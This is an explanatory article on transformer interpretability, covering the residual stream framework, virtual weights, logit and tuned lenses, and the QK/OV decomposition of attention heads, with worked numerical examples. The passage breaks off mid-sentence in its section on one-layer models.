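# The Residual Stream Framework and the Linear Representation Hypothesis in Transformer Interpretability

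## What does a transformer compute between its input and its output?

A transformer is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Most language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. The residual stream framework describes the calculation inside a transformer using one running vector (a list of numbers) for each piece of the text. Every part of the network takes its input from these vectors and adds its output back to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the framework under that name. The linear representation hypothesis is that the concepts a network works with, such as "this text is in French" or "the subject is plural", correspond to directions in the space of these vectors.

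The residual stream framework and the linear representation hypothesis both come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies neural networks' internal computations as well as their outputs. Both are easier to follow with a little geometry and an understanding of what a transformer calculates at each step.

### From text to vectors

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. A token usually includes the space before the word, so "fish" at the start of a text and " fish" in the middle of one are different tokens. The full list of tokens is the model's *vocabulary*. Pythia-70m, the small open model in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens.

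Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the phrase "Thanks for all the" to illustrate a decoder-only transformer, the kind that predicts each token from the tokens before it. The model first replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. It then uses that number to look up the token's vector, called its *embedding*, in a table called the *embedding matrix*, which holds one vector per vocabulary token. *VASAE* (2026), a study of how to name directions inside a network, examines two models, GPT-2 small and the larger Llama-3.1-8B. The table in GPT-2 small has 50,257 vectors of 768 numbers each, or about 38.6 million numbers in total. The table in Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256 vectors of 4,096 numbers each.

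A transformer needs information about word order. Older models supply it by adding a second vector, which depends only on the token's position, to the token's embedding. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) notes that modern models typically introduce this information later, inside the attention layers. In those models, the word "bank" starts as the same vector in a text about rivers as in a text about loans, and the later layers have to distinguish the two meanings.

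### A little geometry

Real models use vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries, but every notion that matters here already works with two or three.

A vector such as (3, 4) is an arrow from the origin to that point. Its *direction* is where the arrow points, regardless of length, so (3, 4), (6, 8) and (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, all share a direction. The *dot product* of two vectors multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so (3, 4) · (0.6, 0.8) = 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. When one vector has length one, the dot product measures how far the other extends in that vector's direction. A dot product of zero means the arrows are at right angles, as with (1, 2) and (2, −1). We use dot products to read a single quantity out of a vector that holds several.

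A *linear map* is a function from vectors to vectors for which mapping a sum gives the same result as mapping the parts and then adding, and scaling the input scales the output by the same factor. A quarter turn, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), is linear. Replacing negative entries with zero is not linear, because applying it to 1 and −1 separately gives results that add up to 1, while applying it to their sum gives 0. A matrix is the table of numbers that specifies a linear map, and applying two linear maps in a row is the same as applying one map whose matrix is the product of their matrices.

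Some linear maps lose information. The *rank* of a linear map is the number of independent directions in its output. The map from (x, y) to (x + y, 2x + 2y) has rank one, because every output lies on the line through the origin and (1, 2). It sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 2), so no later computation on the output can distinguish them. That line is an example of a *subspace*, a set of vectors that contains every sum and every multiple of its members. In three dimensions, the subspaces are the origin, the lines and planes through it, and the whole space. For example, the vectors (x, y, 0) form a horizontal plane, and the vectors (0, 0, z) form a vertical line. The vector (5, 2, 7) can store one piece of information in the plane, as 5 and 2, and another along the line, as 7. Changing the 7 leaves the 5 and the 2 unchanged.

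A *basis* is a set of directions from which one can build every vector in exactly one way. The usual basis in two dimensions is (1, 0) and (0, 1), but (1, 1) and (1, −1) also form a basis. The vector (3, 1) is twice the first of these plus once the second, so its coordinates in the new basis are 2 and 1. The same vector has different coordinates in different bases, so one can't assume that the 500th number in a model's vector means anything by itself.

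A transformer's *weights* are the entries of its matrices. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. Its *activations* are the values it computes from a particular input. For example, suppose a matrix doubles the first entry of a vector and keeps the second. The entries of that matrix are weights, and the result (2, 3) for the input (1, 3) is an activation. The input (4, 1) gives a different activation, (8, 1), from the same weights.

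### What each layer adds

A transformer has a stack of layers between the embedding and the prediction. Pythia-70m has 6, GPT-2 small 12 and Llama-3.1-8B 32. The number of layers and the width of the vectors don't grow in proportion to a model's overall size. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) lists OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with 36 layers and a width of 2,880. That model has about fifteen times as many weights as Llama-3.1-8B but narrower vectors. Each layer has two parts, an attention layer and then an MLP layer.

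*Attention* brings in information from other tokens. In Jurafsky and Martin's example sentence, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", "it" means the chicken. If "tired" is changed to "wide", "it" means the road. A model that works from left to right processes "it" before reaching the last word, so the vector at that point may have to hold information about both candidates. The embedding of "it" contains no information about either, so the model has to get that information from the earlier tokens.

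An attention layer does the fetching with several *attention heads* that work in parallel. Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$. A head applies three linear maps, which produce a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ at every position. It scores each earlier position $j$ by the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$, divides by the square root of the length of these vectors to keep the scores in a workable range, and turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The result is the *attention pattern* $A_{ij}$. The head then takes the weighted average of the values and applies a fourth linear map to bring it back to full width:

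$$\text{head}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The condition $j \le i$ gives every later position a weight of zero, so during training the model can't use the next word to predict it. In the original 2017 transformer, the vectors had 512 entries, and each of the 8 heads used queries, keys and values with 64 entries.

The *MLP layer* (for multi-layer perceptron; Jurafsky and Martin call it the feedforward layer) treats each position separately. In its classic form it applies a linear map into a larger space, replaces the negative entries with zero, and applies a second linear map back:

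$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\, \max(0,\; W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

The entries in the larger space are the layer's *neurons*, and the original model has 2,048 of them in each layer. Many newer models use a more elaborate non-linear step, but the overall structure is the same. Without a non-linear step, the MLP layer would be a single linear map.

### The running sum

Neither part replaces the vector it starts from. Each adds to it. With $x^{(l)}$ for the vector at some position before layer $l$, the update is

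$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \text{attention}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}$$

where the attention output depends on the vectors at this position and earlier ones, and the MLP layer takes as its input the vector after attention has made its addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, unroll this rule. Substitute the formula for $x^{(l)}$ into the formula for $x^{(l+1)}$, then do the same for the layer below, and so on down to the embedding. For a model with $L$ layers, numbered from 0, what remains is

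$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \left(\text{attention}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\right)$$

So the last vector is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers added. In GPT-2 small, this sum has 25 terms: one embedding, twelve attention outputs and twelve MLP outputs. In Llama-3.1-8B, it has 65.

This running sum is called the *residual stream*. Each token position has its own, and information moves between positions only through attention. Elhage and colleagues note that many people had called these vectors embeddings. They preferred a new name partly because they believed that the vector at one token often holds information about other tokens, which the word "embedding" doesn't suggest. Jurafsky and Martin write that the stream mostly represents the current token in the early layers and usually represents the next token near the final layer.

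The terms in the update rule add up, but each later term is a non-linear function of the earlier ones, so deleting one layer's output would change what the layers above it compute. The sum shows what each term contributed on a given input, but not why that term had the value it did.

### From the last vector to a prediction

To predict the next token, the model takes the final vector at the last position and applies one more matrix, the *unembedding* $W_U$, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the vector with a token's row is that token's *logit*, its raw score. Many models reuse the embedding matrix here, turned on its side. The *softmax* function, the same one that turns scores into attention weights, converts the logits $u$ into probabilities:

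$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Exponentials are always positive, and dividing by their total makes the results sum to one. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a token whose logit is one point above another's is about 2.7 times as probable, whatever the two values are.

A toy model with two-entry vectors and a three-token vocabulary illustrates the computation from input to output. Suppose the embedding at the last word of "Thanks for all the" is (1, 0), the only attention layer adds (0, 2) and the only MLP layer adds (1, −1). The final vector is the sum of these, (2, 1). The unembedding rows are (1, 1) for "fish", (1, 0) for "help" and (0, −1) for "the".

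| | "fish" | "help" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the embedding (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| From attention (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| From the MLP layer (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Logit | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Probability | 72% | 27% | 1% |

Because the unembedding is linear, the entries in each column add up to its total, and they show that attention put "fish" ahead. The probabilities don't split this way because the softmax is not linear. Zhang and colleagues say the additive structure matters so much for interpretability because it lets researchers break a prediction down into the contributions of single components. Their equations and those of Barez and colleagues leave out normalisation, which rescales the vector before each layer uses it and complicates this breakdown in real models.

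To write more than one word, the model picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again.

### Why look inside, and for what

Behavioural tests, which judge a model by its outputs, are easy to run and wide-ranging, and Barez and colleagues don't propose giving them up. But a test covers a finite set of inputs, so it can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one. Tests are also less reliable when a model's outputs conceal what produced them, as in deception. The alternative is to study the model's internal computation, which Elhage and colleagues compare to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They hoped this could explain the safety problems of existing models and perhaps help anticipate those of later ones. Barez and colleagues caution that the explanations found so far are often incomplete, and that understanding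 a mechanism doesn't automatically give control over it.

The units of this kind of interpretation are usually called *features*. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the language of a text or whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Researchers often search for features with linear probes and steering vectors. A *linear probe* is a linear function trained to read a property off a model's activations, usually by taking a dot product with a learned direction and checking whether the result passes a threshold. A *steering vector* is a vector that researchers add to the activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour.

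Researchers disagree about what counts as a feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that they use the word both for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment, and for whatever represents that property inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and nodes of a circuit (a subnetwork that carries out some task) among the current meanings, and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts. Barez and colleagues allow any geometric structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it.

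If "feature" means a direction, then "features are directions" is true by definition, and no experiment can test it. Keeping "feature" for the property leaves open how the model stores that property, which is what we want to find out.

### An identity and a hypothesis

The residual stream framework and the linear representation hypothesis often appear together, and both use the word "linear", but they are different kinds of claims. The framework rewrites a transformer's operations in a form that Elhage and colleagues describe as new but mathematically equivalent. The unrolled sum follows from the update rule by substitution alone, so it holds even for an untrained model with random weights. Measurements of a trained model therefore cannot refute the algebra, though one can still ask whether the rewriting is useful or whether a given architecture fits it.

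The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about what training puts into the stream, and it could be false. Suppose a model with two-entry vectors marks questions by length, so that the vector has length 3 for a question and length 1 for a statement, and may point anywhere. The layers' outputs still add exactly in the stream, but no direction separates questions from statements. The dot products of question vectors with any unit vector range from −3 to 3, which includes the whole range for statements, −1 to 1. A non-linear MLP layer could still distinguish the two and use the difference. Barez and colleagues list the hypothesis among the field's assumptions that nobody has rigorously proven, and they distinguish a strong version, about all concepts, from a weak one, about some.

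## How do the parts of a transformer communicate through the residual stream?

In the unrolled sum, the layers' outputs combine only by addition. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. All the computation happens inside the attention heads and MLP layers, which affect one another only through what they add to the stream.

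### Reading and writing

Every layer starts by reading from the stream with a linear map and ends by writing to it, which means applying another linear map and adding the result to the stream. An MLP layer reads with $W_1$, applies a non-linear function, and writes with $W_2$. An attention head reads with its query, key and value matrices and writes with $W_O$. Reading doesn't change the stream, so any number of later layers can read the same information.

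Each attention head adds its output to the residual stream independently of the other heads in its layer. Textbooks usually describe this step as stacking the heads' results into one long vector and multiplying it by one large matrix, which makes the heads look dependent on each other. But if we split the matrix into one block per head, the same product is a sum with one term for each head.

Elhage and colleagues trace the transformer's additive stream to earlier designs: highway networks and LSTMs, both from Jürgen Schmidhuber's research group, and the later residual networks, or ResNets. But ResNets apply non-linear functions to the stream itself or whenever a layer reads from it. Apart from normalisation, the transformer's stream is linear throughout, which Elhage and colleagues call very unusual among neural networks. They say the logit lens, a method that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist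 published in 2020, exploits the same linear structure.

Elhage and colleagues claim credit for using this mathematics to reverse-engineer models, not for discovering it. Dong and colleagues, for example, had already written an attention network as a sum over paths to study what such networks can express. Elhage and colleagues studied small transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers, and they left normalisation out of their main equations.

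### Virtual weights

Because both reading and writing are linear, we can calculate how strongly any layer's output feeds into any later layer. Let $a$ be the activations inside an earlier layer, such as the values of its neurons, and let $W_{\text{out}}$ be the matrix with which that layer writes. It adds $W_{\text{out}}\,a$ to the stream. A later layer reads the stream with its own matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, and by linearity it gets

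$$W_{\text{in}}\,x = (W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}})\,a + W_{\text{in}}\,(\text{everything else in the stream})$$

The product $W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}}$ acts like weights connecting the two layers directly, although the model contains no such matrix. Elhage and colleagues call its entries *virtual weights*. The formula is the same however far apart the layers are, because the layers in between only add terms to "everything else".

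For example, take a stream with three entries and an earlier layer with two neurons. Neuron A writes in the direction (1, 0, 2) and neuron B in the direction (0, 1, 0). A later layer has neuron C, which reads with the weights (1, 0, 1), and neuron D, which reads with (2, 4, −1). Each virtual weight is the dot product of a reading vector with a writing vector:

| | from A | from B |
|---|---|---|
| to C | 3 | 0 |
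| to D | 0 | 4 |

If A has the value 2 and B the value 5, they add (2, 5, 4) to the stream. C reads 2 + 4 = 6, which is three times A's value, and D reads 4 + 20 − 4 = 20, which is four times B's. The two messages share one vector without mixing. D reads both of the entries that A writes to, but gets nothing from A because their contributions, 4 and −4, cancel.

Virtual weights describe only the direct connection between two components. The earlier component could also influence the later one through a layer in between that reads its output and writes something new. A large virtual weight may have little effect in practice, for instance if the earlier component is rarely active, or it may be an accident of the residual stream holding more feature directions than it has dimensions.

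### Channels and bandwidth

The example also shows how a single vector can carry separate channels. A layer can send different information to different later layers by writing to different subspaces. This is easiest for attention heads because each typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

What a layer writes to the residual stream stays in its subspace until another layer removes it, so Elhage and colleagues compare the stream's dimensions to memory or bandwidth. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to check how much of this space the vocabulary takes up. In wide models, the embedding and unembedding vectors lie mostly within a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of the stream free for intermediate results.

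But many components could use this space. Most of Elhage and colleagues' toy models have 12 heads of 64 dimensions per layer and a stream of 768 dimensions, so the heads of a single layer could fill the whole stream if no two of them shared a direction. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about 25 × 4 = 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions, and about as many have yet to read from it. The neurons can't each have their own dimension, so Elhage and colleagues conclude that they must communicate in superposition, through overlapping directions. They expected this crowding to make the stream unusually hard to interpret, which is a major reason they preferred to study virtual weights.

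The factor of 100 comes from counting, not measurement, and is an upper limit on the crowding at any one moment. A neuron whose value is zero on some token writes nothing there, and two neurons that write in the same direction need only one direction between them. Even so, the factor would have to be a very large overestimate for every neuron to have a direction at right angles to all the others.

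### Parts that may erase

If space in the residual stream is scarce, a model could benefit from clearing out information it no longer needs. A component can do this by reading a quantity and writing its negative, which cancels the original in the sum. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some components do this.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports that some MLP neurons have input and output weights with a very negative *cosine similarity*, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is −1 when the vectors point in opposite directions. Suppose a neuron reads with (0.6, 0.8) and writes with (−0.6, −0.8), and the stream holds (2.2, 4.6). The neuron reads 1.32 + 3.68 = 5 and adds (−3, −4), which leaves (−0.8, 0.6). The dot product of the result with (0.6, 0.8) is zero, so the neuron has erased the information in that direction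 without changing the information at right angles to it.

An attention head's matrix $W_O W_V$ maps the stream vector at an attended position to what the head writes to the stream. In some heads, this matrix has large negative eigenvalues, which means that it flips and rescales certain directions. These heads also attend mainly to the current token. Such a head adds a negative copy of part of a vector to that same vector, which can cancel that part.

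Both patterns are consistent with erasure but don't prove it. The weights show what a component would cancel if the information were present, but not whether the information is usually present or whether removing it helps the model. Elhage and colleagues add that these components might delete information only under certain conditions. For example, a neuron that replaces negative values with zero would erase the information it reads when the value is positive, but leave it unchanged when the value is negative.

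### Rotating the stream

So far the examples have used particular coordinates, but nothing in the idealised stream depends on them. Take any rotation $R$, and let $R^{\top}$ be the rotation that undoes it. Multiply the embedding matrix and every writing matrix by $R$ on the left, and every reading matrix, including the unembedding, by $R^{\top}$ on the right. The stream then holds $Rx$ wherever it used to hold $x$. A layer that reads it computes

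$$(W_{\text{in}} R^{\top})(R x) = W_{\text{in}}\, x$$

which is exactly what it computed before. Each layer's activations are unchanged, and so are the logits. The virtual weights are unchanged too, because $R^{\top}R$ cancels in the middle of the product.

The toy model that completed "Thanks for all the" ended with the stream vector (2, 1). Rotating the coordinates by a quarter turn changes this vector to (−1, 2) and the unembedding rows for "fish", "help" and "the" to (−1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The new logits are 1 + 2 = 3, 2 and −1, the same as before, so the model behaves identically even though every vector has different entries.

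Elhage and colleagues express this by saying that the stream has no *privileged basis*. A basis is privileged when the architecture encourages features to line up with single coordinates. MLP neurons have one because the non-linear step acts on each neuron separately. Replacing negative entries with zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), but if we first rotate (1, −1) by a quarter turn, we get (1, 1), which the same step leaves unchanged. No later rotation can make the two results equal, since they have different lengths. Researchers therefore have a reason to ask what neuron 500 of an MLP layer responds to, but no comparable reason to ask about entry 500 of the stream. Although the architecture doesn't favor any coordinates of the stream, training can still make some of them special.

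### Crediting a logit to its sources

The unembedding is also a reading matrix. In their course notes *Formulation*, Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) show that we can apply it to each term of the unrolled sum. This splits each logit into one contribution per component, a method called *direct logit attribution*. The table for "Thanks for all the" was a simple case, with one row for the whole attention layer, but we can also split that layer into its heads.

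Suppose the attention output (0, 2) came from two heads, with head A writing (−1, 3) and head B writing (1, −1). To find out why the model gave "fish" a higher logit than "help", we subtract the unembedding row for "help" from the row for "fish", which gives (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1). We then take the dot product of each component's output with that direction.

| Component | Output | "fish" minus "help" |
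|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Head A | (−1, 3) | 3 |
| Head B | (1, −1) | −1 |
| MLP layer | (1, −1) | −1 |
| Total | (2, 1) | 1 |

Head A accounts for the preference, and head B reduces it. The attention layer's total contribution of 2 hid these opposite effects. The same method works for single neurons. Multiplying the unembedding by an MLP layer's writing matrix gives each neuron's direct effect on each logit.

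Direct logit attribution gives the exact amount each part adds to the logits, but it doesn't reliably predict what an intervention would do, because later parts can respond to the change. Suppose we delete head B, and the MLP layer, which reads the stream after attention, responds by adding (1, −2) instead of (1, −1). The difference is then 0 + 3 − 2 = 1, the same as before, even though head B had an attribution of −1. The opposite can also happen, when a head adds nothing to the logits directly but supplies information that a later head needs.

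### Reading the stream early

The logit lens applies the unembedding to the stream before the last layer. It answers the question of what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing:

$$\text{LogitLens}(x^{(l)}) = W_U\, \text{Norm}(x^{(l)})$$

where Norm is the normalisation that the model applies before its unembedding. In the toy model, which has no normalisation, the lens gives "fish" and "help" 42% each after the embedding. After attention it gives "fish" 88%, and the MLP layer then brings this down to the final 72%.

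On GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that these intermediate predictions move fairly steadily towards the final answer. The lens works less well on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which the lens gives nothing interpretable before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction was often just the input token in more than half the layers.

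They also found that the lens's predictions were systematically biased. They compared the average of these predictions over many texts with the average of the model's final predictions, using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The gap was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. For comparison, the gap between the final predictions of Pythia 160M and those of the far larger Pythia 12B was 0.0068 bits.

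These failures come from two assumptions behind the lens. The first is that the later layers' outputs can be set to zero. This is harmless only if they are close to zero on average, and a network may well learn to rely on a constant amount that later layers always add. The second is that a middle layer stores its provisional answer in the directions that the unembedding reads. The additive structure doesn't require this. What a layer writes persists, but later layers can read it and write it again in another form. Belrose and colleagues found that the stream's statistics differ more between layers that are farther apart.

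Their *tuned lens* corrects for both problems by training a small translator for each layer, made up of a matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$:

$$\text{TunedLens}(x^{(l)}) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l\, x^{(l)} + b_l)$$

Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts each translator so that its predictions come as close as possible to the model's final predictions. Because the target is the model's output and not the correct next word, training doesn't reward the translator for learning information the model lacks. The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens in every model family tested, with much less bias. Removing the directions in the stream that most affected the lens's output also tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output, which is some evidence that the lens and the model rely on similar information.

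Training the tuned lens's translators to match the model's final output can hide intermediate steps. Suppose a model has to name the capital of the country with a maple leaf on its flag, and a middle layer represents "Canada" but not yet "Ottawa". The translator for that layer best matches the final output by turning the direction for "Canada" into the word "Ottawa", so we never see the intermediate step. Barez and colleagues warn of this problem and cite evidence from 2026 that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does.

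Early layers are especially hard to interpret. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that common tokens dominate the tuned lens's top predictions in these layers, whereas the logit lens mostly predicts tokens outside the thousand most frequent. The paper attributes the logit lens's result to a failure to decode these layers. The tuned lens's result is more plausible, but it isn't enough to show that the model itself is predicting common tokens, because a translator that can extract very little from a layer will do best by predicting them anyway.

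The choice between the logit lens and the tuned lens doesn't always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which asks when open models can help explain closed ones, replaced its logit lens with a tuned lens on 100 yes-or-no questions and saw no sign of a significant effect on its results. The authors call this check exploratory because it used a single random seed and only some of the layers.

A newer alternative, the *Jacobian lens*, avoids training a translator to match the final answer. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They calculate how a tiny change to the stream at layer $l$ and position $i$ would change the final stream vector at that position and every later one, and average the result over positions and a thousand prompts:

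$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\,i,\; j \ge i,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x^{(L)}_j}{\partial x^{(l)}_i}\right]$$

The matrix $J_l$ then replaces all the remaining layers, and the model's own normalisation and unembedding follow as usual. The reading lists words that a vector tends to make the model output, now or later, and need not include the next word. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, was asked to count to five while introspecting, the readings included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the reply.

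Even this lens gives noisy and mostly uninterpretable readings in roughly the first third of the model, and its basic form can only find concepts that correspond to a single token. Barez and colleagues estimate that it is useful from about 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers.

Even a clear lens reading can be misleading. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these tools for non-experts, cautions that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. A lens can show what information is recoverable from a vector, but to learn whether the model uses that information, we have to change the vector and see whether the output changes.

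## How does an attention head split into query-key and output-value parts?

Each attention head has four matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, but Elhage and colleagues showed that two products of them are enough to describe what the head does. The product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ determines which positions the head reads from, and $W_O W_V$ determines what it writes based on what it reads there.

### Stacked heads and summed heads

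Before we can factor a single head, we have to separate it from its neighbours by splitting the layer's large output matrix $W_O$ into one block of columns per head. With $r^h$ for head $h$'s weighted average of the values at some position, matrix multiplication gives

$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & W_O^2 & \cdots \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \sum_h W_O^h\, r^h$$

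Suppose two heads of width one have averages 2 and 3, and the columns of $W_O$ are (1, 0) and (1, −1). Multiplying $W_O$ by the stacked vector (2, 3) gives (2 + 3, 0 − 3) = (5, −3). Multiplying each head's average by its own column and adding the results gives the same vector, since 2(1, 0) + 3(1, −1) = (5, −3). Programmers stack the heads because one large multiplication runs faster than many small ones.

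An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so we can calculate each head's contribution separately, but this doesn't guarantee that each head has an identifiable function. If one head writes (3, 0) and another writes (0, 2), the layer's output is (3, 2), the same as if they had written (1, 1) and (2, 1). *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studied this in transformers trained on sequences with several independent hidden factors. The models stored the factors in separate subspaces of the residual stream but didn't necessarily use separate heads for each factor, because the task constrains only the heads' total contribution.

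### Two products inside one head

For a single head with a given attention pattern, the textbook calculation has three steps:

$$v_j = W_V\, x_j, \qquad r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad h(x)_i = W_O\, r_i$$

Substitute the first two into the third. Because $W_O$ is linear, we can move it inside the sum:

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The numbers $A_{ij}$ combine different positions, and the matrix $W_O W_V$ acts on the vector at each position. Elhage and colleagues write this with a *tensor product*, $\otimes$. Let $x$ stand for all the stream vectors together, one per position. Then $A \otimes W$ is the operation that applies $W$ to every vector and mixes the positions according to $A$:

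$$\big((A \otimes W)\,x\big)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W x_j$$

In this notation, the three steps become three operations, where $\text{Id}$ (the identity) means "leave this side alone". Tensor products multiply side by side, so that $(A \otimes B)(C \otimes D) = AC \otimes BD$, and the chain collapses:

$$h(x) = (\text{Id} \otimes W_O)(A \otimes \text{Id})(\text{Id} \otimes W_V)\, x = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\, x$$

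The attention pattern simplifies in a similar way. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of a query and a key:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_Q x_i)^{\top} (W_K x_j) = x_i^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j$$

So $A = \text{softmax}(x^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x)$, where the expression in brackets stands for the table of all these scores. We apply the softmax to each row separately, leaving out later positions. The formula omits the division by the square root of the head's width, which we can absorb into $W_Q$.

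We'll write $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$ for the matrix of the head's *QK circuit* and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ for the matrix of its *OV circuit*. Queries, keys and values no longer appear in the formulas, which depend only on stream vectors and these two matrices.

### Large matrices of low rank

Suppose the stream has 4,096 dimensions and the head has width 128. Then $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are 128-by-4,096 matrices, and $W_O$ is 4,096-by-128. The products $W_Q^T W_K$ and $W_O W_V$ are 4,096-by-4,096 matrices with about 16.8 million entries each, but their rank is at most 128 because each maps its input through a vector with 128 entries.

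The low rank limits what a head can do. Its OV matrix discards at least 3,968 of the 4,096 dimensions at an attended position, and its output lies in a subspace of at most 128 dimensions. The QK matrix compares at most 128 numbers from one position with 128 from the other. Models never calculate the products when they run, since each matrix's two factors together hold only about a million numbers and take much less computation to apply. Even for analysis, Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping the matrices in factored form where possible.

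### The same head calculated twice

This example has three tokens, a three-dimensional residual stream and a head of width one. The stream vectors are $x_1$ = (1, 0, 2), $x_2$ = (3, 1, 1) and $x_3$ = (0, 1, 0). The head computes queries with the weights (1, 1, 0), keys with (1, 0, 0) and values with (0, 1, 2), and it writes in the direction (1, 0, −1). We want its output at the third position.

By the standard route, the query at position 3 is 0 + 1 = 1. The table shows the other quantities.

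| Position | Key | Score | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.114 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.844 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | 1 |

The weighted average of the values is 0.114 × 4 + 0.844 × 3 + 0.042 × 1 = 3.03. Multiplying it by the writing direction gives the output (3.03, 0, −3.03).

By the factored route, we first multiply the matrices:

$$W_{QK} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & -2 \end{bmatrix}$$

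The product $x_3^{\top} W_{QK}$ is (1, 0, 0). Its dot products with the three stream vectors are 1, 3 and 0, the same scores as before, so the attention weights are the same too. The OV matrix turns the stream vectors into (4, 0, −4), (3, 0, −3) and (1, 0, −1). Their attention-weighted average is again (3.03, 0, −3.03).

We could also average the stream vectors first, which gives about (2.65, 0.89, 1.07), and then apply $W_{OV}$ once. The result is the same up to rounding, because mixing positions and transforming vectors are independent operations.

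### Freezing the attention pattern

Elhage and colleagues justify studying the two parts separately with a thought experiment. They imagine running the model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with the recorded patterns in place of the ones it would calculate. The second run skips the softmax, the non-linear step in attention, so in an attention-only model without normalisation the logits become a linear function of the tokens. The first run shows where information moves, and the second shows how each attended token affects the output.

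The OV matrix can also be interpreted without knowing how the attention pattern arose. If the head gives a source token the same weight at two positions, it writes the same contribution from that token at both. In the example, full attention to position 2 would produce (3, 0, −3) for any query.

But the two parts read the same stream vectors, so a change in the input usually affects both. If we replace $x_2$ with (0, 1, 3), its value rises from 3 to 7, and with the old pattern frozen, the first entry of the output would be 6.41. The replacement also lowers the key at position 2 from 3 to 0, so when we recalculate the pattern, the head attends mostly to position 1 and the entry is 4. An analysis with frozen patterns describes the head's contribution on one input, and we need the QK circuit to predict its contribution on another.

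The softmax also makes the attention each source token receives depend on the scores of the others. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces which earlier components cause a head to attend to a particular token. It measures each component's effect on the whole row of scores, because adding 5 to one score moves attention towards that token, while adding 5 to every score leaves attention unchanged.

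*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) applied the same division to masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. Their induction heads copy from earlier or later matches in the text. The QK circuit selects a source position by matching information about neighbouring tokens, and the OV circuit raises the logit of the token there.

### What one-layer models compute

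In a model with one attention layer and no MLP layer, we can follow both circuits all the way to the tokens. Let $t$ represent the input tokens as vectors with a 1 in the entry for the token and 0 elsewhere. The model embeds them, adds the outputs of its heads and applies the unembedding, which multiplies out to

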